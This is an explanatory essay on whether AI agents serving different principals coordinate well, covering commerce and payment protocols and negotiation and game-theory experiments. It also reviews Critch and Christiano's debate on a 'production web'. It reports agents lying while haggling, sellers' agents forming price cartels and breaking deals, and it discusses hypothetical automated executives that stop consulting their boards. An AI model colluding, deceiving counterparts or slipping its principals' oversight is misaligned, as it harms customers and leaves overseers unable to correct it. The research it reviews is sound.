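If the agent buys a fan instead, the records show what Ana authorised, but they don't determine who bears the loss. Mastercard has a similar system called Verifiable Intent. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when Fortune asked who would be responsible for an agent's mistaken purchase, Mastercard pointed to the record and did not name anyone.

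In November 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet in ChatGPT with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The card networks issue a token for each purchase the user approves, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the card number, according to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex*.

### Who built the protocols, and who runs them?

| Protocol | Purpose | Built by | Run by |
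|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP** | Connects agents to tools and data | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation |
| **A2A** | Lets agents find each other and exchange work | Google | Agentic AI Foundation |
| **UCP** | Covers shopping from search to delivery | Google, Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart | A council of ten companies |
| **AP2** | Authorises and records agents' payments | Google | FIDO Alliance |
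| **Verifiable Intent** | Records what a user told an agent to buy | Mastercard, with Google | FIDO Alliance |

The Agentic AI Foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI made the first contributions to it when it formed (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its own competing protocol into A2A two months later. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026).

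The FIDO Alliance is an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. People from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, and people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on how agents prove whom they act for (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Competitors also share the council of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined in April 2026 (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026). Stripe had earlier helped OpenAI write a different shopping protocol, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, released in September 2025, more than three months before UCP.

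### Many backers, few purchases

More than 150 organisations supported the A2A protocol a year after its launch, up from about 50 at the start. Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms, and companies were using it in supply chains, insurance and finance, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The phone maker Huawei has made A2A the standard way for its assistant, Celia, to hand tasks to agents in other companies' apps. Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to phone makers' assistants in the same way.

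These figures probably overstate how much coordination there is between principals. An organisation can support a protocol without using it much. A company may also use A2A to let agents from three suppliers pass work to one another, but those agents all serve the same principal.

Shopping by agent is still rare. Mastercard's chief executive told investors in autumn 2026 that the numbers were not yet significant but were growing every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reported that one of the company's recent milestones was an agent buying a cup of coffee. In Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), the research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will handle the whole purchase for $1.44 billion of American retail sales this year, about 0.1% of the country's online retail sales.

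AP2 had more than 60 supporters by April 2026. In July, Lumar (2026), which sells website-auditing software, still classed it as in "early pilots" and knew of no verified case of an outside company using it in production. UCP has got further. Shoppers in the United States have been able to use it since January, and it reached Canada in November, with the chains lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart and Simons and some Shopify merchants, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (2026). So companies paid for this work before there was much revenue to protect, mostly in the hope of future sales.

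### Why companies give protocols away

The most obvious saving is in engineering. If 50 assistants each need a custom connection to 50 shops, that is 2,500 connections to build and maintain. With a common protocol, each assistant and each shop needs only one, for a total of 100. Every company that joins saves itself work, whatever happens to the others.

Companies also want customers to trust agents with money. In a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy things without their approval, even under conditions they had set. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* warns that uncertainty about who authorised a purchase and who is accountable for it could hold back adoption. It also says that without a common protocol, a user's agent may work with only a few shops. Such an agent would be worth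 less to the customer, so Google has a commercial reason to solve a problem it shares with its rivals.

A company can also give away the protocol and charge for services that depend on it, as British ports did with lighthouses. Mastercard expects to charge when agents use its payment tokens in new ways. Visa has more than 140 participants in a programme that helps shops and payment companies test agents' purchases. A senior executive said in Visa's announcement that "no one company can solve that alone," but Visa earns money when people pay by card, so it can recover the cost of the programme if agents start spending.

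All this bears out Hammond and colleagues' expectation that developers would pay for communication protocols.

### Marketplace owners as paid coordinators

A marketplace owner has a broader interest than any one buyer or seller. Suppose Ana and Ben find the shop's two heaters on an online marketplace that takes 10% of each sale. At $80 a heater, the marketplace earns $16 if both sell this week. If Ana's agent reserves both and buys only one, it earns $8. Limiting each customer to one reservation would get Ben his heater and earn the marketplace up to $8 more, so the owner has a reason to set the limit even without caring about Ben.

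The owner's interest doesn't always match everybody else's, though. Suppose the agents of several shops agree to charge $95 for a heater. Ana and Ben would still buy, since each is willing to spend up to $100, but they would pay $30 more in total. The marketplace's fees would rise from $16 to $19, which gives the owner a reason to do nothing, although it might step in if it feared that shoppers would leave for another site.

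By the same reasoning, a marketplace owner gains from preventing waste on its own site but has little incentive to stop its users' agents from flooding someone else's.

### The Internet's rule against overload

Computers with different owners already send data more slowly when they share a busy Internet connection, which leaves capacity for one another. Data travels in small packets, and when too many reach a link at once, the equipment there discards some. The sender then resends the missing packets, which in the early Internet could make the overload worse. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

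Van Jacobson of the laboratory and Michael Karels of the university solved the problem by changing TCP, the protocol that most computers used to send data reliably. Each sender keeps a limit on how many packets it can have in transit. In the usual version, the sender raises the limit by one packet per round trip while all its packets arrive. It halves the limit when a packet is lost, because a loss probably means the link is full.

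For example, two senders might share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, one with a limit of 70 and the other with a limit of 30. When the link overflows, each halves its limit, to 35 and 15. Both then raise their limits one packet at a time until the link is full again, at 60 and 40. The next cut takes them to 30 and 20, and the next climb to 55 and 45. They approach equal shares without exchanging messages about it.

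A selfish sender can exploit this by never cutting its limit. The other sender keeps backing off, so the selfish one ends up with nearly the whole link. A sender can also gain share by opening extra connections. Each connection gets a roughly equal share, so a sender with nine gets about 90% of a link shared with a sender that has one. If everyone stopped backing off, the overloads of the 1980s could return.

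John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, wrote about this incentive in 1985. He proposed that network equipment serve each sender in turn, so that a sender would gain nothing by flooding the link. Ford ran a private long-distance network on the same protocols, so congestion harmed it directly. Like a marketplace owner, it had a reason to pay someone to think about the problem.

Public money paid for the solution that spread. The US Department of Energy supported Jacobson's work, and the National Bureau of Standards supported Karels's. They built the new rule into Berkeley Unix, whose networking code many computer makers used. In 1989 the Internet's standards body required every computer that used TCP to follow the rule. Nobody checks that every sender does, but most people use whatever their operating system provides, and few would know how to cheat.

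Companies have paid for improvements since then, with mixed results for everyone else. In 2016 Google introduced a method called BBR and used it to make YouTube faster. Ranysha Ware and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that a single BBR connection could take about 40% of a link it shared with 16 ordinary ones, when an equal share would have been 6%. Google later revised BBR, partly to make it share more fairly.

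This history is encouraging about adoption, because restraint spread through software defaults even though any sender could gain by cheating. A few companies supply most personal agents, so they could spread a rule the same way. The history is less encouraging about funding, because governments paid for the rule that protected everyone, and Google's first version of BBR served Google's users partly by making service worse for others.

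### What the agent protocols leave out

The current protocols mostly solve problems for the buyer, the seller and the companies that handle the payment.

| Problem | What current protocols provide |
|---|---|
| **Finding and messaging another agent** | Agent cards, tasks and shopping features |
| **Proving identity and permission** | Signed cards and mandates |
| **Paying safely** | Tokens, spending limits and receipts |
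| **Bargaining fairly** | Almost nothing |
| **Sharing scarce goods** | Nothing, though a seller can set its own limits |
| **Preventing collusion** | Nothing |
| **Protecting outsiders** | A few network-security rules |
| **Restraint among rivals** | Nothing beyond ordinary technical courtesy |

AP2 records the purchase two agents agree on, but leaves the negotiation to them. The order of its steps gives Ana a little protection. The shop signs a price before it receives her permission, so it can't read her $90 limit there and charge exactly that. But it could still ask her agent for the limit during the negotiation, or estimate it from what she has paid before.

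In an example from AP2's documentation, a user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. If 100,000 fans gave the same instruction, AP2 would let every agent prove that it had permission to buy, and the fastest agents would get the tickets. AP2 also bars an agent from reusing a permission until it learns that its first attempt has failed, which keeps a fan from paying twice but doesn't help the fans who miss out.

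Developers can add new kinds of limits to AP2's mandates, so a fan could promise, in a form the venue's software could check, to buy no more than two tickets. But a fan who makes this promise alone gains nothing, just as Ana gains nothing when only her agent shows restraint.

A2A also doesn't prevent collusion. It gives agents a common way to exchange messages, which the agents of two rival shops could use to fix a price as easily as to arrange a delivery. A2A keeps each agent's plans hidden, so a customer couldn't inspect them for signs of price fixing. AP2's receipts would show that Ana paid $95, but not why every shop was charging that much.

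The A2A specification does include small protections for outsiders. An A2A agent can notify another system when a task changes. Under the specification, developers should block notifications to private network addresses, because an attacker could otherwise use them to reach into a stranger's network. Agents should also wait longer between attempts when a notification fails, which is similar in spirit to TCP's rule. Engineers evidently do protect outsiders when the remedy is familiar and easy to implement, but having an agent give up a scarce ticket would be a much larger sacrifice for its principal.

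The organisations that run these protocols have not prioritised the missing problems. The FIDO Alliance's three aims are to let users give agents clear instructions, let services check whom an agent represents, and keep purchases within the user's limits. The Agentic Payments Alliance began in August 2026 with 26 members, including Visa and Mastercard. It will work on authorisation, fraud, loyalty schemes, identity and lobbying regulators, according to Forkast. Even Ghumare's list of what A2A still lacks covers conveniences for developers, such as a directory of agents and a common vocabulary for their skills.

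This division supports Critch's argument more than the number of protocols weakens it. Companies quickly paid for coordination that helped their customers trade, even when competitors could use it. They have done much less for people who lose when those trades go smoothly. However, the protocols are young, and payments had to work before anyone could address how agents share tickets. If agents become common and these gaps remain, the evidence for Critch's argument will be stronger.

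### Coordination on the platform's terms

Companies that coordinate other people's agents may do it mainly to strengthen their own position. A strategy executive at ACI Worldwide called the card companies' race "a land grab for infrastructure standards", and told Fortune that whoever sets the standards could keep the trade for decades. Nawrocki (2026) observed in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation helps Google stay deeply embedded in the new market. UCP is designed to work with many payment systems, but shoppers who use it in Google's Canadian service pay with Google Pay.

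Open governance limits this danger. Google can't easily change A2A to suit itself now that a foundation runs it, and IBM might not have given up its own protocol for one that Google fully controlled. But a company can help run an open protocol and still refuse to deal with a rival's agent. Amazon and Meta were both already on the UCP council when Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September, citing security, privacy and transparency. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, described the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

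Amazon and Meta were negotiating by late November, mainly over advertising and how Muse would present Amazon's search results, according to JawaPos' *Amazon dan Meta Bahas Pencabutan Blokir Muse* (2026), which summarises a Fortune report. Advertising brings in nearly a tenth of Amazon's revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the best heater doesn't look at adverts. Amazon's chief executive has said outside agents may be welcome if there is a fair exchange of value. Any deal will have to satisfy both companies, but it could leave Ana with an agent that shows her sponsored heaters first.

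Like Amazon, other companies want control over agents. eBay bans agents that buy without its permission, and new websites that use the security company Cloudflare now block agents by default on pages with adverts, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature shops on other brands' websites.

Lock-in and fees make this kind of coordination worse for users, but they are also part of why companies pay for it. If nobody could gain an advantage by shaping the standards for agents' purchases, Google and Mastercard would have had less reason to write them and give them away.

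## Do agents built to serve one principal cooperate when they meet?

The protocols that agents follow in late 2026 let them find and pay each other, but contain almost nothing about how to bargain or share scarce goods. If capable, obedient agents bargained and shared well anyway, companies' neglect of coordination research would matter much less. Researchers have tested whether they do by having AI models trade, haggle and set prices against one another. Some agents failed to reach a deal that both principals wanted, some let a stronger agent take most of the gain, and some cooperated at the expense of people outside the deal. More capable models are better at reaching deals, but they don't reliably treat weaker agents or outsiders any better.

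### Haggling over a loaf of bread

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had AI models haggle over cheap groceries. In one trial, one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to buy a loaf of bread from another. The researchers told the buyer that it could always get a loaf elsewhere for $2.64, so any lower price was a gain. They told the seller that it could always sell the loaf elsewhere for $1.32. They didn't tell either one the other's limit, only the range it came from, which was $2.35 to $3.50 for the buyer and $1.20 to $2.35 for the seller.

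In each round, both agents send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they haven't traded after six rounds, neither gains anything.

The buyer opened at $1.50. The seller asked for $3.20, following its private notes to open high and concede slowly. In the second round the buyer went up to $1.75 and mentioned that it could get bread elsewhere for under $2.65, which almost gave away its limit. The seller came down to $2.85 and claimed that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, although it would have gained at that price. In the fourth round the seller claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, and they traded at that price.

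The buyer gained 34 cents and the seller 98 cents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measure welfare by adding the two gains, which gives $1.32 (coincidentally also the seller's limit). The total would have been the same at any price between the two limits. So the total shows that the agents traded, but not that the seller got 74% of the benefit after lying twice.

### Most pairs reach a deal

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 320 trials with each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each model bargained against a copy of itself, and at least 97.5% of trials ended in a trade under every condition. The agents often misled each other but seldom profited from it. For instance, when the seller knew both sides' limits and the buyer knew only its own, the Opus 4.7 buyers still got 69% of the benefit.

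In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), agents negotiated the quantity and payment in a wholesale contract when only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations, and 98.9% ended in agreement. More capable models did better. The three companies' older models achieved 91.0% of the highest possible joint profit, while their best models achieved 98.9%. The older models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best models.

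Both experiments made agreement fairly easy, because a profitable deal always existed and the agents had enough information to know it. Real buyers and sellers often can't tell whether any price would suit them both, so a seller that bluffs about its minimum may lose a sale both wanted.

Training an agent to get better prices can also prevent deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the benefit, which is what a customer might pay for. When the trained model played both buyer and seller, it closed fewer deals than it had before training. In one condition, the two sides together captured 83% of the available benefit, down from 90%.

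Agents also have more trouble when they have many possible partners. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. One customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent had to search for restaurants, ask them questions, compare their offers and pay for one.

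The researchers valued each order at twice the average price of its dishes. If flautas cost $11 on average, Alice would value the right meal at $22, so paying $10 for it would leave her $12 better off. An order that missed any requirement was worth nothing, so paying $10 for the same plate at a restaurant without live music would leave her $10 worse off. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers.

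When the search tool gave each agent the three businesses that suited its customer best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, welfare fell when the number of results rose from 3 to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. This may be partly because the agents rarely compared offers. They took the first of three offers between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, so a restaurant could gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its prices. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may well compare more offers before choosing.

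### When cooperation costs something

In a bargain, neither principal gains anything unless the other agrees, but in a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over the heaters, each does better by defecting. Skill at reaching agreements is therefore not enough to make them cooperate.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two agents that always defect finish with 10 points each, instead of the 30 they would get by always cooperating.

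GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round experiments. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its behaviour than the model's size, generation or use of reasoning before answering. Newer models were not consistently more cooperative. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

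The last round is the most revealing, because a player that defects then can't be punished. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, which helps the other player but loses points for Claude's principal. A company that wanted its agent to serve only its customer could reasonably treat this as a fault and train it away, so current levels of cooperation may not last.

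Larger groups face the same problem with shared resources. In GovSim, a 2024 game, agents fish from a common lake. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units, whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents that each take 10 units per round can fish for all twelve rounds and end with 120 each. If each takes 20 in the first round, they empty the lake and end with 20 each.

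Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did badly in related games where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that groups of OpenAI's o1 earned less than groups of the simpler GPT-4o, and that a group's earnings fell as its share of o1 players rose. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that older models almost always contributed, while reasoning models often took a share of the pot without contributing.

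Newer reasoning models may be better at telling when cooperation is worthwhile. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with partners that tried to exploit them. This was a different game, so it doesn't prove that reasoning models have improved. This selective cooperation also depends on agents knowing how their partners behave. Ana's agent may never meet Ben's again, and it can't be generous to Ben if it doesn't know he exists.

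Some agents don't help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information from one another. The agents lost nothing by sharing, and each had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect play would have, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

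To find out why, Yadav and colleagues had software do one half of the job at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of perfect play, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached 15%. A small bonus for sharing helped models that had this problem. But these agents all had the same goal, and a company that runs a team of agents has a strong reason to pay for a fix. The experiment is therefore better evidence that capable models can fail to cooperate than that the market will leave the failure unfixed.

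### Who gets the better price?

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic ran for its employees' belongings. Agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human involvement once trading began. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, without exchanging the goods, to see whether a better model got better prices. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best.

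For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. The same buyer bought a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The employees didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Some of this is reasonable, because people care about what they buy as well as its price. But if customers can't tell that their agent bargains badly, they have little reason to pay for a better one.

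A more capable agent doesn't always get the larger share of the profit. Liang and Xu found that when the companies' best models negotiated with each other, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the joint profit as a seller, even though it was very good at finding deals that made the total large. Between models from the same company, though, the more capable one got the larger share. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with the weaker GPT-5-mini, swapping which of them was the seller shifted the split by about 17 percentage points, about as much as the largest shift from the same swap between two companies' best models.

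Other evidence suggests that an agent's ability to refuse matters more than its opponent's skill. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues gave one agent $100 and told it to keep as much as possible, while another tried to raise money from it for a cause. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games in both roles. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, and which agent asked explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

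Training quickly changed how much money models gave away. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on conversations in which it persuaded people, as a company might do for a sales assistant. The share of its money that it gave away rose from 12% to 84%. They also trained a smaller model to imitate two models that had hardly ever given anything away, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%.

A developer can protect its customers from a stronger agent by improving its own product, without any agreement with its rivals. This is mostly a problem of single-principal alignment, and the market could solve it if buyers could tell stronger agents from weaker ones. Anthropic's survey suggests that they can't do this unaided, but a consumer magazine could easily run the same trade through several agents and publish the prices.

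The risk of exploitation may grow if only one side improves. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a seller for its own profit and left the buyer unchanged, one version of the seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. The buyer kept agreeing to deals even though it would have done better to refuse.

### Agreeing to overcharge customers

Sellers' agents may also collude with each other even though nobody designed them to, like the algorithms that keep petrol prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous algorithmic collusion. Such cooperation raises prices for customers, who have no agent representing them when the sellers' agents interact.

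Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. Each seller can gain by undercutting the other slightly, so economic theory predicts that the price will fall almost to cost. Most older pricing algorithms eventually reach that price, though some take millions of rounds.

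Agents based on language models, acting as two rival sellers, cooperated in some tests but not in others. When the agents saw a full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price each round, they kept prices high. When they saw only a summary of their own results and changed their plans every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell to nearly the lowest level possible. In further tests, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these tests only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

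One run shows how prices can rise without any agreement. An agent faced a program that raised its price one step whenever it made a sale and lowered it one step whenever it didn't. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price. This split the customers between them, so the program kept making sales and raising its price, and the agent followed. By round 21 both were charging the maximum.

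Real sellers will use different agents, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies have paired nearly identical ones. Bichler and colleagues also tested markets that mixed agent designs. In some of these, one agent held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices could stay above cost. So differences between agents don't guarantee competition. Hiding rivals' prices would also be hard, because a seller's agent can look up any price a shopper can see.

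Agents that can talk to each other may form cartels openly. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run simulated vending-machine businesses with the goal of making as much money as possible. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than earlier Claude models, but also made less money. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 went back to the old behaviour, forming cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It was also the only model to start price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

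Cartels can fall apart when partners can't trust an agent to keep a deal. This makes the agent a poor negotiator, but customers benefit from the competition. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that in a later test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Making sellers' agents more capable or more obedient does not protect customers. A more capable agent can more easily work out that a price war would hurt both sellers, and an obedient one keeps profits high, as its principal asked. Research on making agents cooperate could also help them collude, as Critch feared.

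### From the laboratory to the market

Small changes to an experiment can greatly change how often a model cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of rounds of a prisoner's dilemma when it was given a history of one past round, but in 25% when it was given 80. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however much history they were given. A single cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a product that remembers months of dealings.

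It is also unclear how much an agent's instructions matter. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each would lose by waiting, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the profit. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Changing how much an agent loses by waiting probably has more influence than telling it to bargain aggressively.

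Andon Labs' agents had a much narrower goal than most shop owners do. Besides profit, an owner wants to stay out of court and keep customers, who may notice that every shop charges the same. An agent with fuller instructions might refuse to join a cartel. But plenty of owners will write short instructions, and if their agents form a cartel without messaging each other, the owners may see no sign of it.

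Real products also have safeguards that experiments leave out. Muse asks its user before it buys anything, and companies can have software check that a contract is profitable before an agent signs it. Liang and Xu omitted such checks to see how the models behaved alone. The rate of loss-making contracts they found is therefore probably higher than large companies would see, including Walmart, which already uses AI agents to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. But these checks protect the principal that pays for them, not a customer who faces a cartel.

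Anthropic's market came closest to ordinary life, since people exchanged real goods and lived with the results. But the traders were colleagues, each had $100 from their employer to spend, and one company had made every agent. None of these market experiments measured the loss to someone like Ben, who can't get a heater because another shopper's agent has reserved a spare one.

Most of the experiments used developers' models without further training, guided only by a prompt. A retailer that trains its sales agent to increase its own profits may get an agent that behaves more like the seller that charged buyers more than their limit.

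## Would well-aligned AI make separate coordination research unnecessary?

If AI systems reliably did what their principals wanted, the principals could tell them to work out how to cooperate. People might then have to solve only single-principal alignment themselves, and companies' neglect of coordination research would matter much less. Critch, Christiano, Kosoy and others argued about this in the comments on Critch's 2020 post and on a second post in March 2021.

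### The production web

Critch's second post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or system is to blame. In the main one, companies automate their management to keep up with rivals, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another in a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people many cheap goods, so it is hard to make a legal case against them. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The web then gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

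Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more drives every version. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that leads to much the same result whichever agents carry it out. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough to stop it. One reader thought the stories assumed too much efficiency, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against changes they dislike.

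### Are the companies' systems aligned?

Christiano objected that the story describes ordinary misalignment. He argued that the shareholders want to survive and spend their profits, and that the companies' AI systems betray them because they know how to serve them far better but don't. An aligned chief executive would tell the board what was happening, and if oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories. He also asked how the shareholders' fate was consistent with Critch's view that commercial incentives would solve single-principal alignment.

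Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, automated chief executives stop consulting their boards to keep up with rivals. Each system warns its board that this will make it less aligned, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. The companies agree on simple goals such as producing more, but not on complicated ones such as protecting human values.

Christiano was not persuaded. To him, a system that keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting from what the board really wants was a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

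Critch and Christiano were partly arguing about a word, but the answer affects which research would help. If a system can be both fast and faithful, boards have no reason to give up faithfulness, and better alignment solves the problem. If speed always requires giving up some faithfulness, competition will push every company towards speed until the companies agree to stop. Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on how hard it is to check a system's alignment. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the system probably starts out only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought. If checking takes a large part of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

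Critch's ending may not require AI systems to disobey. Another reader pointed out that companies can harm their own shareholders by trying to raise the share price. A shareholder who lives beside a company's factory may earn a little more when it pollutes the local water and still be worse off. An AI system could therefore hurt shareholders by faithfully following instructions to raise the share price.

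Kosoy and Carl Shulman, who researches long-term risks from AI, largely sided with Christiano. Critch wrote in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* that he had found readers of LessWrong, the forum at the centre of this community, much harder to interest in multi-principal problems than other morally conscious AI researchers. The balance of opinion in the thread is therefore weak evidence of what the wider field would think.

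### How quickly would careful owners fall behind?

For the production web to take over, companies that care only about growth have to overtake those that spend something on people. Christiano thought this overtaking would be very slow. In his example, people save and reinvest 99% of their income on average, but one group saves only 95% because it spends more on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this group's share of the world would have fallen "by about half".

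He didn't show his working, and the simplest calculation gives a smaller loss. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the group's growth rate is 95/99 of the average. When average wealth has multiplied by 10,000, the group's wealth has multiplied by 10,000 to the power of 95/99, or about 6,900. The group therefore keeps about 69% of its original share.

Both figures support Christiano's point. After the economy grows 10,000-fold, a group whose share has halved is still 5,000 times richer than when it started, even though it has spent five times as much of its income as the average saver. That growth takes just over 13 doublings, so the group loses about 3% of its share with each doubling on the simple calculation, or 5% on Christiano's estimate. He thought keeping people safe and maintaining their current quality of life would take quite a small part of such an economy. Taxes already move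 far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

The displacement is slow compared with economic growth, but it might not take many years. The economy would take about three centuries to double 13 times at 3% annual growth, but 13 years if AI enabled it to double every year.

Critch agreed that supporting humanity would take very few resources in the long run, but disagreed about the early period, when companies and countries with powerful AI are still competing for position. In Christiano's example, both groups earn the same return on what they invest. But a company that stops consulting its board may act faster and earn more. If such companies grew by 20% a year and more careful companies grew by 10%, the careful companies' size relative to their rivals would fall to 42% of its starting level in ten years. They would lose more ground while their rivals grew sixfold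 than Christiano's savers lose during 10,000-fold growth.

Christiano asked why owners who care about people couldn't invest just as well as those who don't. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy the ruthless companies or buy shares in them, which would spread their methods. He also drew on a suggestion by the forum writer Wei Dai that groups with uniform values coordinate better than groups with mixed ones, so the industries of two rival countries might cooperate better than the countries do. Christiano didn't see why they would. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so competition should eliminate this kind of generosity.

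Critch never explained convincingly why ruthless companies would help one another. His argument about speed is stronger, but it depends on how much a company gains by not consulting people, and neither of them had a figure for that.

### Asking AI to design the cooperation

Kosoy accepted that AI systems aligned with different users might harm one another, and that designing them differently might prevent this. But she argued that once people have solved single-principal alignment, they can tell even an uncooperative AI to design a cooperative one. She added that uncooperative systems have an incentive to make themselves cooperative if they see even a small chance that others will do the same.

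The earlier example of two developers whose agents could grab stock or show restraint illustrates why a small chance can be enough. Each developer earned 3 if both sides showed restraint, 2 if neither did, and 1 if only its own agents did. Suppose developer A's agents now show restraint only after checking that developer B's agents follow the same rule. If they do, A earns 3. If they don't, A's agents grab stock as before, and A earns 2. If there is a 10% chance that B has adopted the rule, A expects to earn 2.1, up from 2, so the rule is worth adopting if it costs less than 0.1.

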